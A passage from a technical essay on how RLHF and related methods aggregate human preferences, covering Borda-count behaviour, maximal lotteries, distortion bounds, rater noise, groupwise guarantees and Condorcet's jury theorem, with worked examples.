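People who divide into camps do not fit the theorem. In the 60/40 example with equal steps and equal intensities, the residuals among the 60 are +0.4 for B and −0.2 for both R and G. Among the 40, they are −0.6 for B and +0.3 for both R and G. A person's residual for B therefore determines the other two. R is still the utilitarian optimum in this version and still gets the highest score, but only because the steps are equal.

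Residuals can also be more spread out for some responses than for others. Siththaranjan and colleagues simulated responses numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, every rater's utility for a response equals its number. From 0.8 upwards, half the raters get twice that number and the rest get nothing. Average utility equals the number throughout, so the response at 1 is best. But half the raters rank it below everything under 0.8, so it wins only about 55% of its comparisons on average, the same as the response at 0.45. The scores from ordinary preference learning closely followed the Borda count, which peaks just below 0.8. A language model that maximised these scores would avoid the divisive responses and produce about a fifth less average utility than it could.

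The fit can also go wrong when every majority prefers the response with the higher average utility. In another of their examples, response X is worth 10 to 60% of people and 0 to the other 40%. Response Y is worth 3 to 90% and 1 to the remaining 10%, and Z is worth 2 to everybody. The averages are 6 for X, 2.8 for Y and 2 for Z. X beats both Y and Z by 60 to 40, and Y beats Z by 90 to 10. But Y's average share of wins is 65% and X's is 60%, so the reward model prefers Y, which provides less than half as much welfare. The rankings are almost the same as in the 60/40 example, with X in B's place. Borda counts each step in a ranking equally, which greatly understates how much the 60% who prefer X gain from it.

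A general formula explains what the Borda count does to utilities. Let $F_i(x)$ be the share of responses that person $i$ values less than $x$, with ties counting half. Then the Borda count of $a$, including the comparison of $a$ with itself, is

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i\big(u_i(a)\big).$$

The fit in effect replaces each person's utility for a response with the response's percentile among all the responses, then averages the percentiles. If a person's utilities are spread evenly over their range, percentiles preserve the relative sizes of the gaps between them. If the utilities follow a normal curve, percentiles shrink the gaps at both ends relative to those in the middle. Improving a response from average to one standard deviation above average raises its percentile by 34 points, while improving it from two to three standard deviations above average raises it by only 2.

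Percentiles also remove all differences in intensity, which is why pooled comparisons hide the Pell Grant.

### Training that follows majorities

Developers can avoid the Borda rule by training a preference model instead of reducing each response to a single score. A preference model takes two responses and predicts how likely a random rater is to prefer one to the other. In the 60/40 example, it can predict all three shares correctly. Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses the preference model to train a language model to produce responses that do as well as possible against those of any rival model. In practice, the rivals are often versions of the same model from earlier in training.

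Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that the ideal outcome of this training is a maximal lottery, a voting method from the 1960s that returns probabilities instead of a single winner. Let $m(a,b) = p(a,b) - p(b,a)$ be the margin by which raters prefer $a$ to $b$. A maximal lottery gives each response $a$ a probability $\pi(a)$ such that, for every response $b$,

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,m(a,b) \ge 0.$$

A response drawn from the lottery therefore does not lose on average to any fixed rival. At least one such lottery always exists. If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery gives it a probability of 1, so in the 60/40 example it always returns B, with or without G.

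In a majority cycle of three responses, the lottery gives each response a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. In the earlier example with 23 voters, A beats B by 1 vote, B beats C by 3 and C beats A by 7, so the probabilities are 3/11 for A, 7/11 for B and 1/11 for C. C is the Borda winner but appears only 9% of the time. If every voter's true utilities are 1, 0.5 and 0 for their first, second and third choices, matching Borda's equal steps, the lottery has an average utility of 0.50, compared with 0.54 for always choosing C. No lottery can have a higher average utility than the best response in it, so a utilitarian would randomize mainly as a hedge when nobody knows which response is best.

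In the experiments by Maura-Rivero and colleagues, a method of this type gave B almost every time in the 60/40 example, with or without G. When the simulated raters' preferences formed an evenly balanced cycle, the method gave each colour about a third of the time. RLHF instead settled on green, although nothing in the preferences favoured it.

*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a small change in the mix of raters can change the lottery a great deal. The paper uses lotteries to compare language models instead of responses. In its example, English-speaking raters prefer model 1 to models 2 and 3, and model 2 to model 3. Spanish-speaking raters agree except that they prefer model 3 to model 1, so their preferences form a cycle. All the margins are the same size. If 51% of the raters speak English, model 1 is the Condorcet winner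 and gets a probability of 1. At 49%, the pooled majorities form a cycle, and models 1 and 3 get about 49.5% each.

Their solution is a "robust lottery", which maximises its win rate in the group where it does worst. They applied it to votes from LMArena, a public site where people compare chatbots, with the votes grouped by prompt language. The ordinary maximal lottery gave Gemini 2.5 Pro all the probability, while the robust one spread it over four models. In the 60/40 example, a robust lottery that treated the two camps as groups would choose B or R with equal probability, and would do the same if the split were 99 to 1. This protects small groups, but a utilitarian would object that it ignores group size.

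All of these methods still depend on the conditions under which majorities are right about welfare. In the 60/40 example, RLHF makes the better choice if steps and intensities are equal, and Nash learning does if the 60 have sufficiently more at stake than the 40.

### Reward models with shared features

If each response's score can be set independently and raters compare every pair equally often, a response that every rater prefers to another always gets the higher score. When every rater prefers R to G, anyone who prefers G to a third response also prefers R to it. R therefore wins at least as often as G against every other response, and it always beats G, so its score must be higher.

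Real reward models compute all scores from the same parameters, so changing one score usually changes others. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Luise Ge and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can lead linear reward models to violate unanimity. These models describe each response by fixed numerical features and learn one weight per feature. The result holds for a large class of loss functions, including the usual one.

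*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains the counterexample. Each response has two features, with values of (2, 1) for X, (1, 1) for Y and (0, 0) for Z. A larger camp values a response by the sum of its features, so it ranks X, Y, Z. A smaller camp prefers a lower first feature, so it ranks Z, Y, X. Since the camps split in the same proportion on every pair, the best-fitting scores are equally spaced. The model can space them equally only by putting all its weight on the first feature.

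The construction then adds a near-copy of Z with features (−0.01, 0.02). Both camps value it at 0.01 and prefer it to Z, which they value at 0. But the reward model's scores depend only on the first feature, so the near-copy gets a lower score than Z. The full construction also adds near-copies of X and Y, which hardly affects the weights. Comparing Z with its near-copy hardly affects them either, because the two responses are so similar that almost any weights fit that comparison about equally well.

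The choice between two nearly identical responses doesn't matter much by itself, but the reward model applies the same weights to responses that no rater has seen. Suppose the language model later produces a response with features (−10, 20). Both camps value it at 10, more than any of the others, but the reward model ranks it last. Further training would steer the language model away from the response both camps like best.

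Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail with a more flexible reward model, whether the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree or a neural network with one hidden layer of fixed width and bounded parameters. Two features and three raters are enough for it to fail. Their construction for polynomials of degree $d$ requires $d(d+1)+2$ responses, which grows from 8 for degree 2 to 112 for degree 10. These proofs show that failures are possible, but not how common they are in reward models of realistic size.

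Changing the data can help more. Hollender and Kraiczy show that, under further assumptions, linear reward models satisfy unanimity if the differences between compared responses all have the same length and point equally often in every direction. This prevents any one direction from dominating the fit, as the first feature did in the example. The reward model can still contradict majorities, as the Borda rule can even with free scores. Ge and colleagues instead found a voting rule that guarantees unanimity for linear rewards, but it does not work by minimising a loss, so it fits less easily into existing training methods.

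Complete agreement is rare among many raters, and Hollender and Kraiczy are more concerned with training on a short list of written principles, where each principle acts as a voter. A response can then be more helpful, more honest and less harmful than another and still get a lower reward. This is easier for a utilitarian to recognise than most other mistakes, because if everyone would be better off with one response than with another, it has the higher total welfare no matter how strongly each person cares.

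### Few raters per pair

The large-population theorems assume that many people judge the same alternatives. Halpern and colleagues describe preference data as a sparse set of comparisons from a small group of people, and a given pair of responses may have only one label. Suppose that one random rater judges each of the three pairs in the 60/40 example. R then wins both its comparisons 40% of the time, B wins both of its 36% of the time, and each response wins once in the remaining 24%. The labels for a single prompt are therefore weak evidence of what the population prefers.

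A reward model makes up for this by learning from many prompts. Suppose R is a cautious answer, B a blunt one and G an evasive one, and the same kinds of answer appear on 1,000 prompts. If a different random rater compares the cautious and blunt answers on each prompt, the share of wins across all the prompts will be within about 3 percentage points of the population's 40%, with 95% confidence. This works if the model recognises the three kinds of answer wherever they appear, if raters receive prompts at random, and if people's preferences between the kinds are about the same on each prompt. If doctors judge the medical prompts and programmers judge the code, the pooled data don't show what the whole population thinks about either.

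Pooling is harmful when the better answer changes from prompt to prompt and the model can't tell which prompts are which. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) point out in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* that RLHF then in effect holds a Borda election with the prompts as voters. In their example, with three prompts and three strategies for answering, strategy A is best on the first two prompts and worst on the third, B is the reverse, and C comes second on all three. A wins the Borda count with 4 points, against 3 for C and 2 for B. But if the best strategy for each prompt is worth 1, the worst is worth 0, and C is worth 0.9 on the first two prompts and 0.5 on the third, then C has the highest total value, at 2.3, against 2 for A and 1 for B.

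This can happen even if all raters agree and never make a mistake. Prompts, like people, differ in how much is at stake, and comparisons don't record this. Zhao and colleagues think the problem is especially serious when training models to reason. A model that checks its work and revisits earlier steps may look slightly worse on easy problems, where the checking is unnecessary, and do much better on a few hard ones. If the model can't tell in advance which problems are hard, training on comparisons tends to suppress the checking.

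Reward models can sometimes learn which standard applies to a prompt without being told. Siththaranjan and colleagues combined two sets of comparisons, one in which raters had judged helpfulness and one in which they had judged harmlessness. Reward models trained on both sets learned to tell from the prompt which standard to apply, because most prompts in the first set were ordinary requests and most in the second were attempts to get a harmful answer. When two raters want different answers to the same prompt, the prompt doesn't show whose preference to apply.

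Zhao and colleagues conclude that extending this kind of training to tasks that only people can judge requires human scores, which show how much better one answer is than another. An easier option is to tell raters not to mark an answer down for unnecessary checking, but the developer must already know that checking is worth encouraging.

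## How much welfare rankings can lose

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no deterministic method for turning pairwise comparisons into one score per response can order responses by average utility for every population. This holds even if the method receives unlimited comparisons of every pair, each from a randomly drawn person who makes no errors.

The 60/40 example shows why. Here are two sets of utilities that produce exactly the same rankings:

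| | The 60 (B, R, G) | The 40 (R, G, B) | Average for B | Average for R | Better response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even steps | 1, 0.5, 0 | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.60 | 0.70 | R |
| Steep drop after B | 1, 0.2, 0 | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.60 | 0.52 | B |

Every comparison comes out the same in both cases, so a deterministic method must return the same scores for both and be wrong in one of them. Adding raters or collecting complete rankings would not help. A method that chooses between B and R by coin toss is right half the time in each case.

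But the mistakes in this table are small. Choosing B when the steps are even lowers average utility by 0.10, and choosing R when there is a steep drop lowers it by 0.08. The theorem does not establish how large such losses can get.

### Distortion

Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein proposed a measure of this loss in 2006. Take a set of rankings and consider every set of utilities that could lie behind them. The distortion of a choice is

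$$\max_{u}\ \frac{\max_a W_u(a)}{W_u(\text{chosen alternative})},$$

where $W_u(a)$ is the average utility of $a$ when people have the utilities $u$. If the rule chooses at random, the denominator is the expected average utility. A distortion of 1 means that the choice is always optimal, and a distortion of 2 means that it might deliver only half of what was possible. The distortion of a rule is its distortion on the worst set of rankings.

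The ratio makes sense only if utilities are limited, because otherwise one person could value an alternative at a billion and everyone else's preferences would hardly matter. In *Optimal Social Choice Functions* (2012), Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues assume that each person's utilities are never negative and add up to 1. People can still have unequal stakes. In the Pell Grant case, a low-income student could have utilities of 1 for seeing the information and 0 for not seeing it, while a high-income student has 0.45 and 0.55. The low-income student then has ten times as much at stake. If 20% of students are low-income, showing the information gives an average utility of 0.56 and hiding it gives 0.44, a ratio of 1.27. In the worst case for hiding it, the high-income students are indifferent and the ratio is 1.5.

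In the 60/40 example, the worst case for R is that the 60 care only about B and the 40 are indifferent between all three responses. B then averages 0.73 and R 0.13, so R's distortion is 5.5. The worst case for B is that the 60 are indifferent and the 40 care only about R. R then averages 0.6 and B 0.2, so B's distortion is 3. If only one response can be chosen, B therefore minimises distortion. A lottery that picks B with 55% probability and R with 45% reduces the distortion to 1.58, because no single set of utilities is bad for both responses.

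The bounds get worse as the number of alternatives, $m$, grows. Suppose half the people rank $a$ first, half rank $b$ first, and the rule picks $a$. If $b$'s supporters value only $b$, and $a$'s supporters value every alternative at $1/m$, then $b$ has $m+1$ times the welfare of $a$. Some rankings allow even larger ratios, and every deterministic rule has a distortion that grows at least in proportion to $m^2$. Plurality voting's distortion grows no faster than that. At least $1/m$ of the people rank its winner first, and each of them values it at $1/m$ or more, so its average value is at least $1/m^2$. No alternative can average more than 1, so the distortion is at most $m^2$.

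The Borda rule and all Condorcet-consistent rules have infinite distortion. Suppose three equally large camps have different favourites, and everybody ranks the same fourth alternative second. That alternative beats each favourite by two to one and also wins the Borda count. But if people care only about their favourites, its average utility is zero.

If a rule can choose by lottery, the lowest possible distortion grows roughly like $\sqrt m$ for $m$ alternatives. Boutilier and colleagues prove that no rule can do better than $\sqrt m/3$ on every set of rankings. For example, suppose there are 100 alternatives and ten equal groups of voters, each with its own favourite. Any lottery gives at least one of the ten favourites a probability of at most 10%. If that group values its favourite at 1 and everything else at 0, while all other voters value every alternative at 0.01, the favourite's average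 utility is 0.109 and every other alternative's is 0.009. The lottery's expected average utility is then at most 0.019, so the favourite's is at least 5.7 times as high.

They also construct a lottery whose distortion is within a very slowly growing factor of $\sqrt m$. A simpler version uses a new scoring rule, the harmonic rule, which gives 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. If each person's utilities add up to 1, the alternative they rank in place $k$ is worth at most $1/k$ to them, because the alternatives above it are worth at least as much. An alternative's harmonic score is therefore an upper limit on its total utility. Half the time, the simpler lottery picks an alternative with probability proportional to this score, and half the time it picks one uniformly at random. Its distortion is at most $2\sqrt{m(\ln m + 1)}$, or about 47 for 100 alternatives.

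### Worst cases and averages

The Borda rule's infinite distortion is a poor reason for developers to replace it with plurality voting. It arises when nobody gets any utility from a second choice, and people's utilities rarely look like that. Boutilier and colleagues call the worst-case model the least practical of the three they study. In their experiments with a random utility model and a real data set, the Borda rule had very low distortion on average.

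In their average-case model, Apesteguia and colleagues' result about the best scoring rule still holds when a person's utilities for different alternatives are correlated, as long as the distribution treats all alternatives alike.

The average-case theorems are more useful to someone who knows roughly how utilities are distributed, because they identify the rule that does the most good under that distribution. Distortion is more useful to someone who doesn't know this, or who wants to find out whether the information is worth collecting. If 95 of the 100 raters belonged to B's camp instead of 60, B's distortion would fall from 3 to 1.16. A developer could then choose B without surveying anyone's utilities, as long as it is acceptable to compare people by scaling each person's utilities to add up to 1. With a 60/40 split, a survey could prevent a much larger loss.

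The ratios also depend on where zero is set. With even steps, R averages 0.7 and B 0.6, a ratio of 1.17. If every response were worth 10 more to everybody, the ratio would be 1.01, although choosing B over R would still lower average welfare by 0.1. A low distortion can therefore mean either that the responses differ little or that even the worst one is far above zero.

### What inconsistent choices reveal

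The analysis so far assumes that raters make no errors. Surprisingly, errors make it easier to find the response with the highest average utility if they are concentrated among raters who are nearly indifferent. Those raters choose almost at random, so their choices tend to cancel out, while raters with a lot at stake choose consistently.

Suppose person $i$ chooses $a$ over $b$ with probability

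$$\sigma\big(\beta\,(u_i(a) - u_i(b))\big).$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model again, but with each person's own utilities instead of one score for everybody. The number $\beta$ measures how reliably people pick the response they prefer. When $\beta$ is 0, they choose at random, and when it is very large, they almost never pick the one they like less.

For small gaps, the logistic curve is nearly a straight line, with $\sigma(t) \approx \tfrac12 + \tfrac t4$. Averaging over all people and all rivals, and counting a comparison of $a$ with itself as half a win, gives

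$$\text{average share of wins of } a \;\approx\; \frac12 + \frac{\beta}{4}\Big(W(a) - \overline{W}\Big),$$

where $\overline W$ is the mean of $W$ over all responses. When $\beta$ is small, the Borda rule therefore ranks responses by average utility. This doesn't require equal steps between places, and it allows one camp to have more at stake than the other.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) trace the idea to a simpler model by Caragiannis and Procaccia. If each person's utilities add up to 1 and each person votes for one alternative with probability equal to their utility for it, then each alternative's expected number of votes equals its total utility.

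Noise can tell apart the two cases in the first table, which no method could do with error-free comparisons:

| | Even steps | Steep drop after B |
|---|---|---|
| Better response | R | B |
| R beats B, no errors | 40% | 40% |
| R beats B, $\beta = 1$ | 51.9% | 47.8% |
| R's average share of wins, no errors | 70% | 70% |
| B's average share of wins, no errors | 60% | 60% |
| R's average share of wins, $\beta = 1$ | 57.1% | 52.9% |
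| B's average share of wins, $\beta = 1$ | 53.5% | 55.6% |

With $\beta = 1$, both the Borda rule and the majority of recorded choices pick the better response in each case. When the steps are even, the 60 prefer B to R by only 0.5 and choose B 62% of the time, while the 40 prefer R by 1 and choose it 73% of the time, so R wins.

The advantage disappears when people become too consistent. With $\beta = 10$, people choose the option they prefer 99.3% of the time when the gap is 0.5, so doubling the gap hardly changes their choices. R then beats B only 40% of the time, as it does without errors. In this example, the majority switches from R to B when $\beta$ reaches about 2.6.

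The same effect could also get the Pell Grant information shown. Suppose again that 80% of the students lose 1 from seeing it and 20% gain 10. If everyone has the same $\beta$, a majority of the recorded choices favours showing the information as long as the high-income students choose their preferred answer less than about 62% of the time. Above that rate, the majority favours leaving it out, because the high-income students' choices become more consistent while the low-income students already choose the information almost every time.

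Noise also makes the differences between options smaller, so detecting them takes more comparisons. In the even-steps case with $\beta = 1$, it takes about 2,700 comparisons of R and B before R's lead exceeds the 95% margin of error. With $\beta = 0.1$, it takes about 150,000. For noise to help, the errors also have to depend on the size of the gap and be independent, because errors don't cancel if many raters make the same mistake.

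### Guarantees for noisy choices

Gölz and colleagues derive bounds on how much welfare different training methods can lose under this model. They assume that everyone has the same $\beta$ and that utilities lie between 0 and 1, which is less restrictive than requiring them to add up to 1. People may otherwise disagree in any way. The bounds apply as the number of comparisons grows without limit.

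The proof for Nash learning is short. Let

$$\ell = \frac{\sigma(\beta) - \tfrac12}{\beta}.$$

For gaps $t$ between 0 and 1, the curve $\sigma(\beta t) - \tfrac12$ lies below its tangent $\tfrac{\beta}{4}t$ and above the straight line $\beta \ell t$. It follows that the share $p(x,y)$ of choices that favour $x$ over $y$ satisfies

$$p(x,y) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \beta\Big(\tfrac14 W(x) - \ell\,W(y)\Big).$$

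Nash learning ideally produces a lottery $\pi$ that does not lose on average to any rival, including the best response, $a^*$. If we set $y = a^*$ and average over the lottery, the left-hand side is therefore at least 0. Rearranging the right-hand side gives

$$\frac{W(a^*)}{W(\pi)} \;\le\; \frac{1}{4\ell} \;=\; \frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

For the Borda rule, the argument uses the inequality twice, so the bound is the square of this number:

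| $\beta$ | Chance of choosing correctly when the gap is 1 | Bound for Nash learning | Bound for the Borda rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 2.34 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

Unlike the classical bounds, neither bound depends on the number of responses. Borda's true worst case may be better than its bound, but for large $\beta$ it is at least roughly $\beta$, about twice the figure for Nash learning.

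No method can guarantee less distortion than Nash learning if each person makes only one comparison. To see why, suppose $\beta = 4.6$ and 18.7% of people value one special response at 1 and all others at 0. The other 81.3% value the special response at 0 and every other response at 0.1. The minority chooses the special response 99% of the time and the majority chooses it 39% of the time, so the special response wins half of its comparisons. All other pairs also split evenly. Every comparison is then a coin toss, so no method can tell from the data which response is special, although its average utility is 0.187 and that of the others is 0.081. With many responses, any method will almost certainly choose one of the others. Making the majority's utilities smaller raises the ratio of the two averages to as much as 2.34.

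This limit might not hold if developers recorded which comparisons came from the same person. In the example, some people would choose the special response almost every time, and a method could use that pattern. If one person judged every pair many times with independent errors, developers could even work out all of that person's utility gaps. But real raters remember their earlier choices, and the usual training methods don't use such patterns. Gölz and colleagues prove that the limit still applies to Nash learning and the Borda rule when each person makes several comparisons.

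How reassuring the table is depends on what counts as a gap of 1. Gölz and colleagues get a $\beta$ of 4.6 by assuming that a person would choose the worst possible response over the best possible one only 1% of the time, and they consider a distortion of 2.34 quite reasonable for a worst case. But a gap of 1 has to match the largest stakes anyone has. Suppose a few people have a hundred times as much at stake as everyone else, so that most people's gaps are around 0.01, and most people still choose their preferred response 73% of the time. Then $\beta$ is 100, and the bound for Nash learning is 50. So the guarantee is weakest when stakes are very unequal, unless people with little at stake choose almost at random.

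Nash learning has a better worst case than a reward model, but it does worse for some populations. In the 60/40 example with even steps and $\beta = 10$, it returns B, the worse response, while a reward model ranks R first.

### Close to the starting model

When developers keep the trained model close to its starting point, distortion is measured against the best model that is equally close. This constraint makes the results for reward models much worse, because the distortion under RLHF can grow exponentially with $\beta$. Nash learning keeps the same bound, whichever pairs the raters see.

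The construction behind this result has three responses, which could be an excellent answer, a passable one and a useless one. Let $\beta = 10$, and suppose that almost everybody values them at 1, 0.1 and 0 respectively, but one person in 5,000 values the useless answer at 1 and the other two at 0. Because of this small minority, the useless answer beats the excellent one in 0.0245% of their comparisons, while the passable answer beats the excellent one in only 0.0223% of theirs. If almost every comparison shown to raters includes the excellent answer, the reward model therefore ranks the useless answer above the passable one.

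This would do no harm if the language model learned to give the excellent answer. But if the starting model almost never gives that answer, and the trained model has to stay close to the starting one, training shifts probability from the passable answer to the useless one, whose average utility is 500 times lower.

In this example, the answers that raters compare are very different from the starting model's. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) shows that this mismatch causes the exponential loss. When RLHF cuts off extreme reward scores before using them in training, its distortion in a representative case is proportional to $\beta B$, up to logarithmic factors. Here $B$ is an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's frequency in the comparisons and its frequency in the starting model's output. Without a mismatch, the distortion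 grows only in proportion to $\beta$, as it does for Nash learning. Developers who collect comparisons between the starting model's own responses therefore avoid the worst of this loss.

The 2025 paper also shows that RLHF's distortion can be arbitrarily large, even for a fixed $\beta$, if the two responses in a comparison are not drawn independently. Gölz and colleagues raise this concern about LMArena, then called Chatbot Arena, which ranked language models by the same kind of fit. The site showed new and highly ranked models more often, so its pairs were not independent draws. The theorem shows that the fit doesn't rule out large distortion in general, but it doesn't show that the site's rankings were badly wrong.

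### Different answers for different groups

All these bounds apply to a system that treats every user the same. A chatbot that knows something about its users could do better. In the 60/40 example with even steps, giving B to the 60 and R to the 40 yields an average utility of 1, compared with 0.7 for the best single response.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning to this situation. The developer lists some groups in advance, such as older users or experts, and the system can see who belongs to which. If the groups don't overlap, the developer can run Nash learning separately for each. But an older user may also be an expert, and can receive only one answer. Treating every combination of groups separately would split the data into as many as $2^K$ parts for $K$ groups.

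Their method, Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), instead keeps one lottery for each group and gives each user a weighted average of the lotteries for their groups. After each comparison, it updates the lotteries and weights of all the user's groups. With enough data, each listed group gets the same guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population, measured against the best single lottery for that group. The number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but in inverse proportion to the size of the smallest group.

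The guarantee improves when group membership helps predict what people want. If all members of a group share a favourite response, and the system is allowed to give it to them every time, the group's distortion approaches 1. Grouping cannot improve the worst case if membership is unrelated to preference.

Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They treated the ratings as utilities, simulated one comparison per person, and measured the result on people whose comparisons they had not used. With error-free choices, the group with the highest distortion averaged 1.08 under GLHF and 1.28 under Nash learning. Picking a coffee at random gave 1.12. Nash learning raised average utility for the whole population but lowered it for several groups. With $\beta = 4$, the group with the highest distortion averaged 1.09 under GLHF and 1.27 under Nash learning.

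In a second test, a language model rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing sixteen personas. With error-free choices, the highest distortion in any group was 1.07 for GLHF, 1.36 for Nash learning and 1.74 for a random answer.

These results suggest that the method works, but the tests were quite favourable to it. The researchers chose the coffee groups partly by looking at a sample of the data set aside for this purpose, and the second test had no human raters. As with the German surveys of politicians, the ratings also leave out any stakes too large for the scale.

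### Steady raters count for more

The guarantees for noisy choices all assume that everyone has the same $\beta$. Pivato reports an objection by Jeffrey Banks and John Duggan to similar models of elections, which is that a common scale for noise is itself a comparison between people. Suppose person $i$ has their own sharpness, $\beta_i$. Their choices depend only on the product $\beta_i u_i$. If we double someone's utilities and halve their $\beta_i$, every probability stays the same, so no amount of data about choices can separate the two. For small gaps, the share of choices that favour $a$ over $b$ is about

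$$\frac12 + \frac{1}{4n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \beta_i\,\big(u_i(a) - u_i(b)\big).$$

The comparisons therefore reveal a weighted total in which more consistent raters count for more, whether or not they care more. A rater may be consistent because a response matters a great deal to them, or because they read carefully, know the subject, or have judged thousands of similar pairs.

Suppose the 60 are experienced raters with $\beta = 2$ and the 40 are beginners with $\beta = 1$. With even steps, R is still the better response, but B now beats R in 55% of comparisons and wins the Borda count with an average share of 61% to R's 57%. The Borda count would have chosen R without noise, so noise makes the result worse here.

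This is the same problem as unknown intensity, with $\beta_i$ in place of the intensity $c_i$, and some of the same replies apply. If steadiness is unrelated to what people want, differences in steadiness average out in a large population. When noise is heavy, B wrongly wins only if its supporters are more than a third steadier than R's. That could happen if one camp prefers technical answers and the other prefers simple ones, since experts may both prefer technical answers and judge them more consistently.

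Nash learning also has a weaker guarantee when steadiness varies within limits. If everyone's $\beta_i$ lies between $\beta_{\min}$ and $\beta_{\max}$, we can multiply each person's utilities by $\beta_i/\beta_{\max}$. The rescaled utilities still lie between 0 and 1, and everyone's choices now fit the same steadiness, $\beta_{\max}$, so the original bound holds for the rescaled utilities. Rescaling shrinks each person's utilities by at most a factor of $\beta_{\max}/\beta_{\min}$, so the distortion in true utilities is at most the original bound times this ratio. If $\beta_i$ ranges from 2.3 to 4.6, the bound rises from 2.34 to about 4.7.

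A developer could also try to measure steadiness separately. For instance, all raters could judge the same test pairs on a question in which nobody has a personal stake, such as which of two summaries leaves out a fact. Raters who make more errors on these pairs would then get a higher weight on other prompts. This could correct for careless reading, but it assumes that all raters are equally motivated on the test pairs and that each is as careless on other prompts as on the test pairs. It would also make the estimates noisier, because the least reliable raters would get the most weight.

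Finally, one could define a unit of utility as the gap between two answers at which a person picks the better one 73% of the time. Everyone then has a $\beta$ of 1 by definition, and the objection no longer applies. But a utilitarian has little reason to maximise total utility measured this way, because it would give more weight to a rater who reads both answers carefully than to one who skims them, even if both benefit equally from the better answer.

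## Disagreement as error and as difference

In the 60/40 example, 60 raters prefer B to R and 40 prefer R to B. They may disagree because one response is better and some raters misjudged it, or because they want different things. Conitzer and Sandholm (2012), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, contrast these two views of voting. On the first, votes are noisy evidence about which alternative is best, and a voting rule should find the answer that the evidence supports. On the second, there is no right answer, and a voting rule should find an outcome that serves the voters' combined interests.

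The difference matters most to the 40, who lose nothing by getting B if they have merely misjudged it.

### One right answer and fallible raters

Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, is the classic argument for trusting a majority on the first view. Suppose one of two answers is correct, and each of $n$ raters independently picks it with probability $p$. If $n$ is odd, the majority is right with probability

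$$\sum_{k>n/2}\binom{n}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

When $p$ is above one half, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the group grows. With $p = 0.6$, a single rater is right 60% of the time, a majority of five 68% and a majority of 101 about 98%. But when $p$ is below one half, adding raters makes the majority less likely to be right. With $p = 0.4$, a majority of 101 is right only about 2% of the time, compared with 40% for a single rater.

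The same formula describes panels drawn at random from a divided population. A larger panel is then a better guide to what most people want, but it doesn't show that the majority's choice does more good.

For three or more alternatives, Condorcet assumed that a voter puts each pair in the right order with some probability $p > \tfrac12$, independently of the other pairs. Let $T$ be the total number of pairwise preferences in the votes, and $A(\rho)$ the number that agree with a ranking $\rho$. If $\rho$ is the true ranking, the probability of the votes is

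$$p^{A(\rho)}(1-p)^{T-A(\rho)} = (1-p)^T\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{A(\rho)}.$$

The ranking that makes the votes most probable, called the maximum-likelihood estimate, is therefore the one that agrees with the most pairwise preferences, which is the Kemeny ranking. Condorcet solved the problem for two and three candidates, and Peyton Young proved the general result in 1988. In the 60/40 example, the ranking B, R, G agrees with 20 more preferences than R, B, G, so with $p = 0.6$ the votes are about 3,300 times as probable under B, R, G.

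Finding the best response is a slightly different task from finding the best ranking. If all six rankings are equally likely beforehand, the chance that B is best is the sum of the chances of the two rankings that start with B. In the example, B is most likely to be the best response if $p$ is above about 0.505. Below that, when raters do little better than guess, R, the Borda winner, is most likely to be best.

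Other assumptions about errors lead to other rules. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that every scoring rule is a maximum-likelihood estimator for some pattern of independent errors. Suppose the chance that a rater puts the best response in a given place is proportional to $2^s$, where $s$ is the number of points for that place. Multiplying these chances over all raters gives a probability proportional to 2 to the power of the response's total points, so the votes are most probable if the response with the most points is the best one. For the Borda rule with three responses, raters would put the best response first 4/7 of the time, second 2/7 and last 1/7. The votes in the example would then be $2^{20}$, or about a million, times more probable if R is best than if B is best.

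So believing in a single right answer doesn't settle whether it is B or R. If raters instead put the best response first 90% of the time, second 6% and last 4%, the right points for each place are the logarithms of these probabilities. Rescaled so that last place gets 0 and first place gets 1, second place gets only 0.13. This is well below the one third required for R to win, so B is the better guess.

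None of these patterns fits the example very well. Under Condorcet's assumption, every pair should split in about the same proportion, but everybody prefers R to G while B and R split 60 to 40. Only two of the six possible rankings occur. The votes look much more like those of two groups with different preferences than those of 100 people making errors about one correct ranking. Full rankings can therefore contain evidence about whether people disagree because of error or because their preferences differ, but a developer who collects only comparisons of B and R won't have that evidence.

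Some well-known voting rules are not maximum-likelihood estimators for any pattern of independent, identical errors. If two sets of votes each make the same answer the most probable, the combined set must also make it the most probable, because the probabilities multiply. Instant runoff fails this test. Suppose 3 people rank C, A, B; 4 rank A, B, C; and 6 rank B, A, C. The rule eliminates C, whose votes pass to A, and A wins by 7 to 6. In a second group of 13, with B and C swapped in every ranking, A wins again. When the two groups are combined, B and C have nine first places each and A has eight, so the rule eliminates A first. Conitzer and Sandholm use the same test to rule out Copeland, minimax and ranked pairs.

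This objection to those rules is weaker than it may seem, because the choice of rule hardly matters when many raters make only independent mistakes of the kind Condorcet assumed. A large enough group then gets every pairwise majority right, so all Condorcet-consistent rules choose the best alternative. The Borda rule does too, since the best alternative wins the largest share of its comparisons.

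### Two defences of the same rule

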